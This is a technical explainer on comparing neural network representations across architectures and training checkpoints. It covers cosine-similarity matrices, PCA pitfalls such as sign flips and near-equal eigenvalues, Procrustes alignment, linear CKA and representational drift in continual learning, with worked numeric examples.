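# Comparing neural network architectures by tracking their representations during training, and the risks of reading geometry from PCA plots

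## How learned representations are recorded, compared and plotted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the final output suits the task. The lists of numbers between input and output are the network's representations of the input, and they result from training rather than a programmer's choices. Researchers compare these representations across architectures, which differ in their kinds of layers, layer sizes or connections. They want to know whether different networks learn to represent the same inputs in similar ways, and when in training differences appear.

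Researchers record, compare and plot learned representations mainly with tables of similarities between inputs and with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that reduces hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two or three that can be plotted. PCA plots are easy to make and persuasive, but they can mislead. Some show curves, circles or waves that the network never learned, and others leave out structure that it did learn. To judge a PCA plot, readers need to know something about how its numbers were produced.

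### Recording a network while it learns

A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for one input at one layer, with one number for each unit (or neuron) in the layer. Language models also have an embedding table, which holds a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Stacking the vectors of n inputs as rows gives a matrix with n rows and one column per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) start every comparison from this matrix in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, their survey of similarity measures.

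To follow a network through training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of all its weights at chosen moments, and run the same inputs, called the probe set, through each one. The probe set has to stay fixed because otherwise a change in the representations could come from either the inputs or the network. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image network on 20 classification tasks in a row, saved a checkpoint after each task, and passed the same held-out images from the first task through all 20 checkpoints. They also removed the network's batch normalization layers, which store running averages of the training data, because those averages would have shifted with every new task and confounded the measurement. Comparisons between separately trained networks also use a fixed probe set. *FlowGenesis* (2026), for example, uses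 one random sample of 1,000 test examples for all the networks in a comparison.

Two architectures can end up with similar representations but form them in a different order, which only checkpoints saved during training show. Accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing representations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with the same outputs may have quite different representations, although networks with different outputs must differ internally somewhere unless the last layer alone accounts for the difference. Si and Qin found that, within single training runs, accuracy on the first task stayed high while the representations of its images kept changing.

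### No shared coordinates

The numbering of units in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change what the network computes. Unit 5 might respond strongly to striped images in one network and have nothing to do with stripes in another. This can happen even when both networks have the same architecture, since a new seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights, is enough to produce a different arrangement. *FlowGenesis* matches neurons between networks by their input weights, output weights and biases, and leaves out the weights between neurons because their coordinates depend on the order of the neurons. Different architectures often have layers of different sizes as well, and a vector from a layer with 512 units can't be subtracted from one with 2,048.

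Similarities between items do not have this problem. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Length drops out. Here are four items in a network with two units and in a network with three:

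| Item | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (2, 11, 10) |
| B | (4, −3) | (14, 5, −2) |
| C | (−4, −3) | (−2, −11, −10) |
| D | (−4, 3) | (−14, −5, 2) |

The columns have nothing visible in common. For items A and B, though, the two-unit network gives (16 − 9) / (5 × 5) = 0.28, and the three-unit network gives (28 + 55 − 20) / (15 × 15) = 0.28. Every other pair agrees too, so both networks have the same cosine-similarity matrix:

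| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.28 | −1 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.28 | 1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| D | −0.28 | −1 | 0.28 | 1 |

The three-unit vectors are the two-unit vectors placed on a tilted plane and made three times as long. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) explains that, in general, such tables work across architectures because they contain the relations between items and none of the raw activations.

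Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation leaves the table unchanged, as does reordering its units. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should ignore exactly these changes. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument by Raghu and colleagues that two representations should count as the same if any invertible linear map connects them, even one that stretches and shears, because the next layer could undo it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Kornblith and colleagues, argues for ignoring only rotation and overall scaling. One reason it gives is that training is itself sensitive to stretching. The other is that when a layer has more units than the probe set has items, invertible linear maps can turn practically any representation into any other, so a comparison that ignores these maps makes all networks look identical. The second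 reason matters a lot because large layers are often combined with small probe sets. Ignoring rotation can also be a mistake, because some word embeddings have meaningful axes, such as one running from "dark" to "bright", and rotation destroys that meaning.

Within a single training run, an image's vector at one checkpoint can also be compared with its vector at another, because unit 5 at one checkpoint is the same unit as unit 5 at the next, with slightly different weights. Si and Qin take the cosine between the two vectors and average it over the probe set to fill a checkpoint-by-checkpoint matrix. They also compute the item-by-item matrix at each checkpoint. The two kinds of matrix can disagree completely. Rotating every vector of the two-unit network by 90 degrees, so that (4, 3) becomes (−3, 4), makes the cosine between old and new 0 for every item but leaves the item-by-item matrix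 unchanged. Only the item-by-item matrix can be used to compare architectures.

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides existing measures of similarity between representations roughly into two groups. Some fit an explicit mapping from one network's units to the other's. Others compare item-by-item matrices, often using a single score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1.

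### PCA, step by step

An item-by-item matrix for 500 items contains 124,750 different pairs, too many to read, so researchers use plots. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) explains PCA with the example of a ball on a spring, which moves back and forth along one line. Three cameras film it from odd angles and each records two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers to describe one-dimensional motion. PCA replaces the six original axes with new perpendicular ones, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For the ball, the first new axis is the line of motion, and the others mostly capture camera noise. The method assumes, as Shlens points out, that the directions with the most variance are the interesting ones.

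For a network the procedure has four steps.

1. Take the item-by-unit matrix X, with n items in rows and p units in columns, and subtract from each column its own mean. Every unit now averages zero over the probe set.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S = XᵀX / (n − 1). It has p rows and p columns, and each entry tells how strongly two units vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are the directions v for which Sv is simply a multiple of v; the multiple is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the items along that direction. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. They are the principal components PC1, PC2 and so on.
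4. Project the items. The coordinates of all n items on component k are the entries of Xvₖ.

Principal components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S because they are the directions of greatest variance. The variance along a unit vector a is aᵀSa, and setting the derivative to zero under the length constraint gives Sa = λa. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, gives this derivation and shows that the same directions also minimize the squared error of reconstructing the data from k components. The explained variance is the sum of the chosen components' eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

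Dividing each of the four items' vectors by its length turns item A in the two-unit network into (0.8, 0.6). The column means are already zero. XᵀX has 2.56 and 1.44 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so PC1 is the first unit, with 64% of the variance, and PC2 is the second, with 36%. In the three-unit network, the first two components are mixtures of units, along (2, 2, 1) and (−2, 1, 2), and the third has no variance. The projected coordinates are the same in both networks, with A at (0.8, 0.6) in both plots, up to a choice of sign.

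A PCA plot that leaves out some components is a projection, which can shorten the distances between items but never lengthen them. Items that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the full space, but items that look close together may be far apart too. In *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes*, Horiike and Fujishiro (2025) studied this for the corners of high-dimensional cubes and found that the plot preserves the original distances least accurately for points around its origin.

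### The same coordinates from the similarity matrix

There is another route to the plot, and it never uses the units. Multiply the centred X by its own transpose in the other order. XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, and each entry is the dot product of two items. Now let v be a component of length 1, so that XᵀXv = λv. Multiply both sides by X:

XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv)

So the list of projected coordinates, Xv, is itself an eigenvector of the item-by-item matrix, with the same λ. Its squared length is vᵀXᵀXv = λ. If uₖ denotes the eigenvector of XXᵀ with length 1, then

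Xvₖ = √λₖ · uₖ

and the right-hand side needs only the item-by-item matrix. (These λ are n − 1 times the variances in step 3, because XᵀX has not been divided by n − 1. The plot is the same.) *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression* (2020) gives the same link between the two sets of eigenvectors. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*, prove the general statement: classical multidimensional scaling, an old method for drawing a map from a table of similarities, is equivalent to PCA.

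We can check this on the four items. The cosine matrix above has eigenvectors u₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½) with λ₁ = 2.56 and u₂ = (½, −½, −½, ½) with λ₂ = 1.44. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives entries of ±0.8 (√2.56 × ½) for the first and ±0.6 (√1.44 × ½) for the second. These are the PCA coordinates of A, and calculating them this way doesn't require knowing how many units the network had.

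A similarity matrix and a PCA plot are therefore two views of the same object only if both use the same centring and scaling, which they don't by default. PCA subtracts the mean vector and keeps the lengths, while cosine similarity ignores the lengths and doesn't subtract the mean. Adding 10 to the first unit for all four items in the two-unit network changes A to (14, 3) and C to (6, −3). The PCA plot of the raw vectors stays the same because centring removes the shift, but the cosine between A and C rises from −1 to 0.78. Doubling the length of A alone changes the plot but leaves every cosine the same.

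The two agree if each vector is divided by its length before the columns are centred. The equivalent of column centring for the matrix is double centring, which subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. Many PCA routines can also rescale each column to equal variance, which can change the result substantially. In a SOCR example with six measurements on 33 participants in a Parkinson's study, the first component held 87% of the variance without rescaling and 53% with it. For a network, rescaling also makes the result depend on the network's individual units, so rotating the representation changes it.

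### Why two PCA plots do not line up

If a researcher fits PCA separately to checkpoints 10 and 100, or to two architectures, and prints the plots side by side, readers will compare the positions of points between them. That comparison is worthless for several reasons.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, with the same eigenvalue, and which one a program returns depends on the algorithm and even on the computer. SOCR ran two standard R routines on the same Parkinson's data, and the largest entry of PC1 was 0.93 in one and −0.93 in the other. Flipping the sign of PC1 mirrors the plot, so a cluster can move from the left side to the right without any change in the network.

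Principal components with close eigenvalues can swap order or mix during training. For example, the largest eigenvalue at one checkpoint might be 5.0, along a direction that separates animals from vehicles, and the second 4.9, along a direction that separates large things from small ones. If a little more training raises the second to 5.1, PC1 now separates by size and PC2 separates animals from vehicles, so the plot is reflected about its diagonal. An even smaller change can mix the components. If the variances along the two original directions stay at 5.0 and 4.9 but their covariance rises from 0 to 0.05, a hundredth of the larger variance, the components rotate by 22.5 degrees, since the angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / (5.0 − 4.9). With variances of 5.0 and 1.0, the same covariance would rotate them by only 0.7 degrees.

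*The curse of isotropy* (Szwagier and Pennec, 2023) is named for the limiting case in which two eigenvalues are truly equal. The cloud of points is then round in the corresponding plane, and no direction in that plane is better than any other. PCA still returns two perpendicular axes, but their directions depend on chance variation in the sample, and more data does not help. Measured eigenvalues are never exactly equal, so Szwagier and Pennec use a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters to decide when the simpler assumption of equality explains the data better. They conclude that at 1,000 samples, any neighbouring pair with a relative gap below 21% should count as equal. At 100 samples, the threshold rises to about 46%. By their formula, it would take roughly 240,000 samples to distinguish eigenvalues of 5.0 and 4.9, which have a relative gap of 2%.

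The criterion assumes independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution, which a hand-picked probe set doesn't provide. Other criteria that the two tried put the threshold at 1,000 samples nearer to 10 to 20%, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. But 2% is below the threshold under every criterion. In nearly all of the classical datasets they checked, some pair of components fell below the threshold, often among the leading ones that people interpret.

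Finally, even with stable signs and well-separated eigenvalues, the axes of two separate fits are different directions. PC1 might correspond to brightness at checkpoint 10 and to object category at checkpoint 100. An item's representation may therefore have moved a long way even if the item is plotted at (2, 1) both times, or hardly moved even if its plotted position changes a lot. When the fits come from different architectures, the axes also belong to different spaces.

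Climate scientists have the same problem when they run one climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions, apply PCA to maps of air pressure, and treat the components as recurring weather patterns. Here grid points take the place of units, and moments in time take the place of items. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problems with this method. In ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, the second winter component over the North Atlantic is the "East Atlantic" pattern, with 14.9% of the variance, and the third is the "Scandinavian" pattern, with 11.5%. The gap is only 3.4 percentage points, so a small shift in a simulation can reverse their order. The review shows two runs of the same model with the patterns in opposite orders.

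For two patterns over the southern Pacific, the gap in ERA5 is about one point. Their order was reversed in 90% of the runs of the model E3SMv2 and in none of the runs of MIROC-ES2L. Removing the average response shared by all runs of a model lowered the rate for E3SMv2 to 48%, but raised it from 15% to 32% for a third model, CESM1. Shields and colleagues warn that these percentages depend heavily on which runs are sampled, so they are not a ranking of the models. They do show how often "component 2" is a different pattern from one run to the next.

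### Putting networks on common axes

The easiest fix is to match components after computing them. Climate researchers correlate each component of a run with an observed pattern, flip the sign if the correlation is negative, and reassign components that fit a neighbouring pattern better. The same method works across architectures if one correlates the item coordinates uₖ, which have one entry per item regardless of the number of units. Matching corrects sign flips and components that have swapped order without mixing. It helps little when components are mixed, because no single component matches. Shields and colleagues also report models for which different measures of fit give different matches, so someone has to inspect them and choose.

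Within one training run, a joint fit avoids the need to match separate fits. It involves stacking the matrices of all checkpoints into one tall matrix, centring it, finding one set of components, and separating the points by checkpoint only when drawing them. Si and Qin did this with their image networks. They kept 512 components, which captured roughly 70 to 90% of the variance depending on the training method, and passed them to UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing two-dimensional maps, which they also fitted once to all checkpoints. They used the maps only as illustration and based their numerical claims on measures such as cosine similarity.

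Fitting PCA jointly to stacked checkpoints has its own biases. The checkpoints with the most variance dominate the fit, so if activations grow during training, the late checkpoints largely determine the axes. The components must also account for both movement between checkpoints and differences between items, and PCA produces smooth curves from such trajectories even when the steps are random. Stacking also requires each column to mean the same thing in every block, so activations from two architectures can't be stacked without first being aligned.

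Another option is to use a fixed reference basis by fitting PCA to one checkpoint, usually the last, and projecting all the others onto its components. Positions are then comparable across checkpoints, but the plot cannot show variation in directions the reference lacks, such as a grouping that forms early and dissolves before the end. The climate review describes a similar limitation. Fixed patterns from observations work well for simulations of the recent past but badly for past or future climates in which the patterns themselves change. Patterns also change during training, so I expect a fixed basis will usually have the same problem there.

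Procrustes rotation works across architectures. It takes the representations R and R′ of the same probe set in two networks and finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one as close as possible to the other:

minimize ‖RQ − R′‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. Flips, swaps and mixtures of components are all rotations or reflections, so the procedure undoes them together, provided it runs on the full representations or on many components. Aligning two finished two-dimensional plots works poorly, because rotating within the plane can't recover something that PCA put on the third axis of one network. The distance that remains after the best rotation measures how much the networks differ. For the four items, this distance is zero once each vector has length 1.

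Layers of different width need an extra step before they can be compared. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) pads the narrower representations with zeros, then repeatedly rotates all models towards a common template that starts as their average. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses 26,074 text sequences to rotate the representations of nine language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, into the 5,120-dimensional space of a 12-billion-parameter model. It rejects zero-padding, arguing that empty coordinates bias similarity measures. This objection applies only if the padded vectors are not rotated afterwards, because padding and then rotating gives exactly the same set of possible results as mapping the narrow space directly into the wide one.

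Procrustes looks for the best possible match, so the match should be tested on items that were not used in the fit. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) uses PCA to reduce the representations of five models to a common number of dimensions before rotating them. A first version fitted the PCA on all the probes, including the test probes, which inflated accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. In any PCA of a small probe set, the number of probes also limits the number of dimensions. Each fit in this paper used 128 probes, and 128 centred points span at most 127 dimensions. Performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of dimensions, which was first interpreted as a property of the models, but the plateau coincided with the PCA limit and so is no evidence about them.

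The remaining remedy is to compare the subspaces that the axes span instead of the individual axes. For two networks, the overlap is half the sum of the squares of the four dot products between the two leading item eigenvectors, u₁ and u₂, of one network and those of the other. It is 1 if both pairs span the same plane and 0 if the planes are perpendicular. This is a two-component version of the eigenspace overlap score in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. In the example with eigenvalues 5.0 and 4.9, swapping the two components reduces the correlation between the old and new PC1 from 1 to 0, but the overlap stays at 1.

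Szwagier and Pennec also recommend moving from single components to subspaces for interpretation. They cut 500 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from photographs of flowers, then grouped the first two components together and the next three together. The single components were hard to interpret by eye, but samples from the two groups showed families of coarse patterns in every orientation. However, a subspace score does not measure how the items lie within the subspace, and it depends on which components are grouped. If the second and third eigenvalues are close, the plane of the first two components is as unstable as a single axis whose eigenvalue is close to its neighbor's. If the eigenvalues fall off smoothly, there is no good place to separate the groups.

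## A convolutional and a recurrent network compared by cosine-similarity matrices

A familiar stimulus evokes brain activity that changes over days and weeks, even when behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Si and Qin tested whether artificial networks also drift when they learn one task after another, and whether the amount of drift depends on the method that keeps them from forgetting. They tracked two very different architectures, a convolutional network for images and a recurrent network for short cognitive tasks.

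### Two networks and four learning rules

The convolutional network is the ResNet-18 from the previous section, which passes an image through four stages of filters that respond to small patches. Its 20 tasks covered 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, five per task. The recurrent network has 256 units whose activity depends on the current input and on their own activity a moment earlier. It learned 18 tasks, and in each trial it waits, receives a stimulus such as a direction, and then responds, in some tasks after a delay. The probe set again came from the first task. Si and Qin trained ten networks with different initial weights for every condition.

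They compared four learning rules in the convolutional network:

| Learning rule | How it treats old tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Ignores them | Learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalizes changes to weights that mattered for them | Representations almost frozen, later tasks learned poorly |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Penalizes changes to the network's outputs for the old classes | Intermediate retention and gradual drift |
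| Experience replay | Mixes 300 stored examples per old class into training | Best retention, with steady drift |

### Across checkpoints and within one

The checkpoint-by-checkpoint matrix M measures drift. If r_t(x) is the vector for image x at checkpoint t, the entries of M are:

M(i, j) = mean over x of cos(r_i(x), r_j(x))

The item-by-item matrix G describes how the images are arranged at a single checkpoint t:

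G_t(a, b) = cos(r_t(a), r_t(b))

Averaging the entries of M at each distance from its diagonal gives a curve of similarity against the number of tasks in between. Sorting the rows of G by class makes the classes appear as blocks.

The 90-degree rotation in the previous section changed M but left G fixed. A series of small rotations can have the same effect and look like steady drift. If each new task turned every vector of the two-unit network by 4 degrees, the entries of M would be 0.998 for neighbouring checkpoints, 0.77 for checkpoints ten tasks apart and 0.24 for the first and last, but G would be identical at all 20 checkpoints. G can't change while M stays fixed, because if each vector turns by at most 4 degrees, the angle between any two items changes by at most 8.

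Under replay, M declined smoothly as the number of intervening tasks grew, and the vectors in later stages changed faster than those in earlier ones. To find out how much of this change was rotation, Si and Qin compared the G matrices of different checkpoints using CKA, which scores the agreement between item-by-item matrices from 0 to 1. In stages 2 to 4, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Much of the drift therefore left the arrangement of the images roughly intact, but some of it changed that arrangement, since a pure rotation would have kept CKA at 1.

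Stage 1 is odd because CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, and varied a lot from network to network, although the vectors of early stages changed more slowly. One possible explanation, which Si and Qin did not test, is that CKA subtracts whatever all the images have in common, while a plain cosine does not. If the common part is large, small changes of angle can rearrange most of what remains.

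Some replay runs tested whether drift matters for learning by adding a penalty for moving the first task's representations in stages 3 and 4. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but lowered accuracy on newly introduced tasks. This doesn't prove that drift itself helps, because the penalty may also block useful changes that have nothing to do with drift.

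### The recurrent network

With naive training, the recurrent network lost the ability to do most earlier tasks. With replay, accuracy stayed at 0.95 or higher in nearly every test. The few exceptions included tests that Si and Qin ran on tasks requiring a response towards the stimulus, just after the network had first learned to respond in the opposite direction.

For this network, Si and Qin used Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. With replay, the correlation fell between the first and last checkpoints to 0.59 for the complete activity of all units over a trial, about 0.63 for each unit's average activity over the trial, and about 0.43 for the time course of single units. They conclude that the network preserved mean activity better than timing.

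Part of that gap may come from how the two measures are calculated. The correlation between two lists of 256 averages stays high as long as the units with high average activity stay the same. The time-course correlation subtracts each unit's average first, so stable differences between the averages can't raise it.

### What the study shows about architecture

The comparison shows that replay can combine stable performance with steady drift in both architectures, but not which network drifts more or why. The networks had different tasks, inputs and training algorithms, and the main figures come from different measures. EWC and LwF did not work reliably in the recurrent network, so only naive training and replay are available for both. The item-by-item matrices can't be compared between the networks either, because the rows of one stand for photographs and the rows of the other would stand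 for trials. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training both networks on the same tasks in the same order and comparing them with the same probe set and measure.

The comparison of learning rules is more reliable because it holds the architecture and tasks fixed. However, networks trained with EWC learned later tasks poorly, so their representations may have changed little partly because they learned less. Si and Qin treat EWC as a reference for a nearly frozen network and do not rank the rules. They also used only one task order.

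### Shared offsets

A shift shared by all items, like the one in the previous section, can greatly change the cosines between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995, although the distance between them hasn't changed. Even a shift twice as long as the parts that distinguish the items gives unrelated items a cosine of 0.8, if the shift and those parts are all at right angles to one another.

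Offsets are common in networks. A standard ResNet sets negative values to zero at the end of each stage, which gives the resulting vectors a shared positive offset. If two unrelated vectors are drawn from a standard normal distribution and their negative values are set to zero, their cosine is about 1/π, or 0.32. For such a network, a value of 0.32 in M could mean that nothing specific to the image has survived.

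Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured the effect in *Ablating Archetypes* while checking a claim that a feature-finding tool gives the same features on every run. They grouped a network's activations into clusters and computed the average cosine between the cluster centres, which was 0.362 in the language model Pythia-160m and 0.298 in the image model DINOv2. After centring, the averages were 0.002 and −0.001.

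Centring almost guarantees an average cosine near zero. For n centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine between different vectors is exactly −1/(n − 1), so the six pairs in the previous section's four-item table average −1/3. The useful information is which pairs lie above or below the average, but this can be hard to see in spaces with many dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that once the offsets are removed, cosines cluster near zero and become difficult to tell apart.

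Centring also discards information. If every probe image is a dog, it removes whatever the network represents about dogs in general. If it uses each checkpoint's own mean, it removes any movement shared by all items, which may be part of the drift under study. Centring makes every cosine depend on the rest of the probe set too, because adding images shifts the mean.

### A few very large dimensions

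Suppose two items both have the value 1 on 99 units, but on the hundredth unit one has the value 30 and the other −30. They agree on 99% of the units, but their cosine similarity is (99 − 900)/(99 + 900), or about −0.80.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that this happens in real language models. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's share. In XLNet's last two layers before the output, one of the 768 dimensions dominated, and in one of those layers it supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, the recomputed cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. Large values in such dimensions often just marked a full stop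 or the first position in the text.

The problem is widespread but not universal. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 text models and found that in nine of them a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. In GPT-2 it held 41%, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Removing the ten leading principal components made cosines in the nine models agree better with the test labels, raising the average rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten models, the same step lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the leading components carried useful information. Removing ten random directions from the nine models had very little effect.

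The size of the dominant values also changes during training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Extreme values were absent at the start. They grew until the end of training in middle layers, but peaked early and then shrank in many of the first and last layers. A cosine matrix can therefore change between checkpoints because one coordinate is growing. The largest activations also differ widely between models, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025).

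*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that very large activations also occur in an image network, ResNet-18, where they build up gradually from layer to layer. Si and Qin used a modified ResNet-18 with different normalization, so their network may not show this pattern. If it does, cosines in the later stages depend on fewer channels than cosines in the earlier ones, which makes the stages harder to compare.

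### Scales that training leaves open

Sometimes the scale of each axis is arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Tripling the first coordinate of every item vector and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by three leaves all predictions unchanged. But it changes the cosine between the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.8, because they become (3, 1) and (3, −1).

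Whether this freedom exists depends on the training objective. One common objective penalizes only the product of the two sets of vectors, so every rescaling is equally good and the cosines are arbitrary. One permitted choice of scales even gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another objective penalizes the two sets separately, which fixes the scales, though not necessarily at values that make the cosines meaningful. The mathematics covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble in deep networks. One reason to agree is that if a unit only sets negative values to zero, tripling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes the cosines without changing the network's output.

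Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the objective and disappears if training keeps every item vector at length 1. Normalizing after training does not fix it, because the arbitrary scales have already changed the angles. This is right in most cases, but the proof misses an exception. The four items of the previous section, at length 1, are (±0.8, ±0.6). Multiplying the first coordinate by 3/4 and the second by 4/3 gives (±0.6, ±0.8), which also have length 1, but the cosine between A and B changes from 0.28 to −0.28. This cannot happen if the set of items is sufficiently varied.

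### Standardizing and its cost

Standardizing centres each unit and rescales it to the same variance, which removes offsets, dominant dimensions and arbitrary scales of individual units. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, of the remedies they compared, standardizing produced similarities that best matched human judgements of word similarity overall. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still varied so much that they dominated the cosine similarities.

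Standardising each unit removes all differences in variance between units, so a unit that carries mostly noise counts as much as one that separates animals from vehicles. Brzozowski and Chung also object that standardisation depends on the individual units, which they consider arbitrary axes in a language model's residual stream, so they only centre the activations.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. Between Pythia-160m and other models, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in all 12 comparisons. The axes are thus not completely arbitrary, and measures that ignore rotation miss a little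 real agreement between models. But a difference of 0.02 is a weak argument for standardizing. It is safer to compute separate matrices from raw, centred and standardized vectors. If two architectures differ only in the raw version, the difference probably comes from an offset or a few units.

### Tokens in a minimal transformer

One probe set is easy to use for many models when the probes are words. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a very small transformer, the architecture used in current language models, on 92 three-word sentences such as "robin can fly". The sentences describe eight living things: two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. After training, the similarity matrix of the eight words' embeddings had an average correlation of 0.73 with the matrices of ten pretrained language models.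 Eight words make only 28 pairs, so the agreement may reflect little more than the division into plants and animals.

Jones and McClelland report that the embeddings develop much like the network's outputs, which they analyse in detail. The network first learned which completions fit the middle word, for example that "can" precedes "fly" or "grow" but not "wings". It learned to use information about the living thing later and more slowly. That information passes through four weight matrices, while information about the middle word passes through only two.

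It then learned broad distinctions before fine ones. Jones and McClelland split the training data into independent patterns by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and tracked the strength of each pattern in the outputs. An earlier theory of simple linear networks predicts that a pattern of strength s in the data, starting at strength a₀ in the network, reaches half its final strength at time

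t = (τ / 2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

where τ depends on the learning rate. Stronger patterns should therefore appear sooner. In the transformer they did, although it is not linear: plants separated from animals first, then trees from flowers, and finally the pine from the oak. In between, the network made a mistake that children also make. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, and the predicted probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first, then fell once the network began to distinguish the two trees.

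## The layers of image networks compared during training

Researchers usually compare whole layers of image networks because these networks have no table with one vector per word. A layer may produce anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands of numbers per image. The most common score for comparing layers is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Si and Qin applied to their item-by-item matrices.

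### Linear CKA

Let A be the activations of one layer, with n images in rows and units in columns, and B the activations of another layer for the same images. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖²_F / (‖AᵀA‖_F ‖BᵀB‖_F)

where ‖ ‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. AᵀB has one entry for each pair of units, one from each layer, so the layers can have different widths. The top of the fraction also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in AAᵀ and BBᵀ, the two tables of dot products between images. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers.

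As an example, let A hold the four vectors of the two-unit network from the first section: (4, 3), (4, −3), (−4, −3) and (−4, 3). Let B be a layer with a single unit, whose values for the same items are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Then AᵀB is (16, 0), and its squared entries add up to 256. AᵀA has 64 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(64² + 36²) ≈ 73.4, and BᵀB is 4. The score is 256 / (73.4 × 4) ≈ 0.87. If the single unit's values are 1, −1, −1 and 1 instead, they are proportional to the second column of A, and the score is 0.49.

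The gap comes from variance. If A has item eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and B has vⱼ with μⱼ, another way to write the score is

CKA(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

so the components with the most variance dominate it.

Like the cosine-similarity matrix, CKA stays the same when a layer is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, so the two-unit and three-unit networks of the first section score exactly 1. Unlike that matrix, it also does not change when a constant is added to a unit. It does change when a single unit is stretched. Comparing A with a copy whose second unit is tripled gives 0.65, and so does replacing that unit with nine copies of itself. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this sensitivity to duplicated units in general. It can affect comparisons between architectures, because a wide layer may contain many near-copies of a feature that a narrow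 layer represents once.

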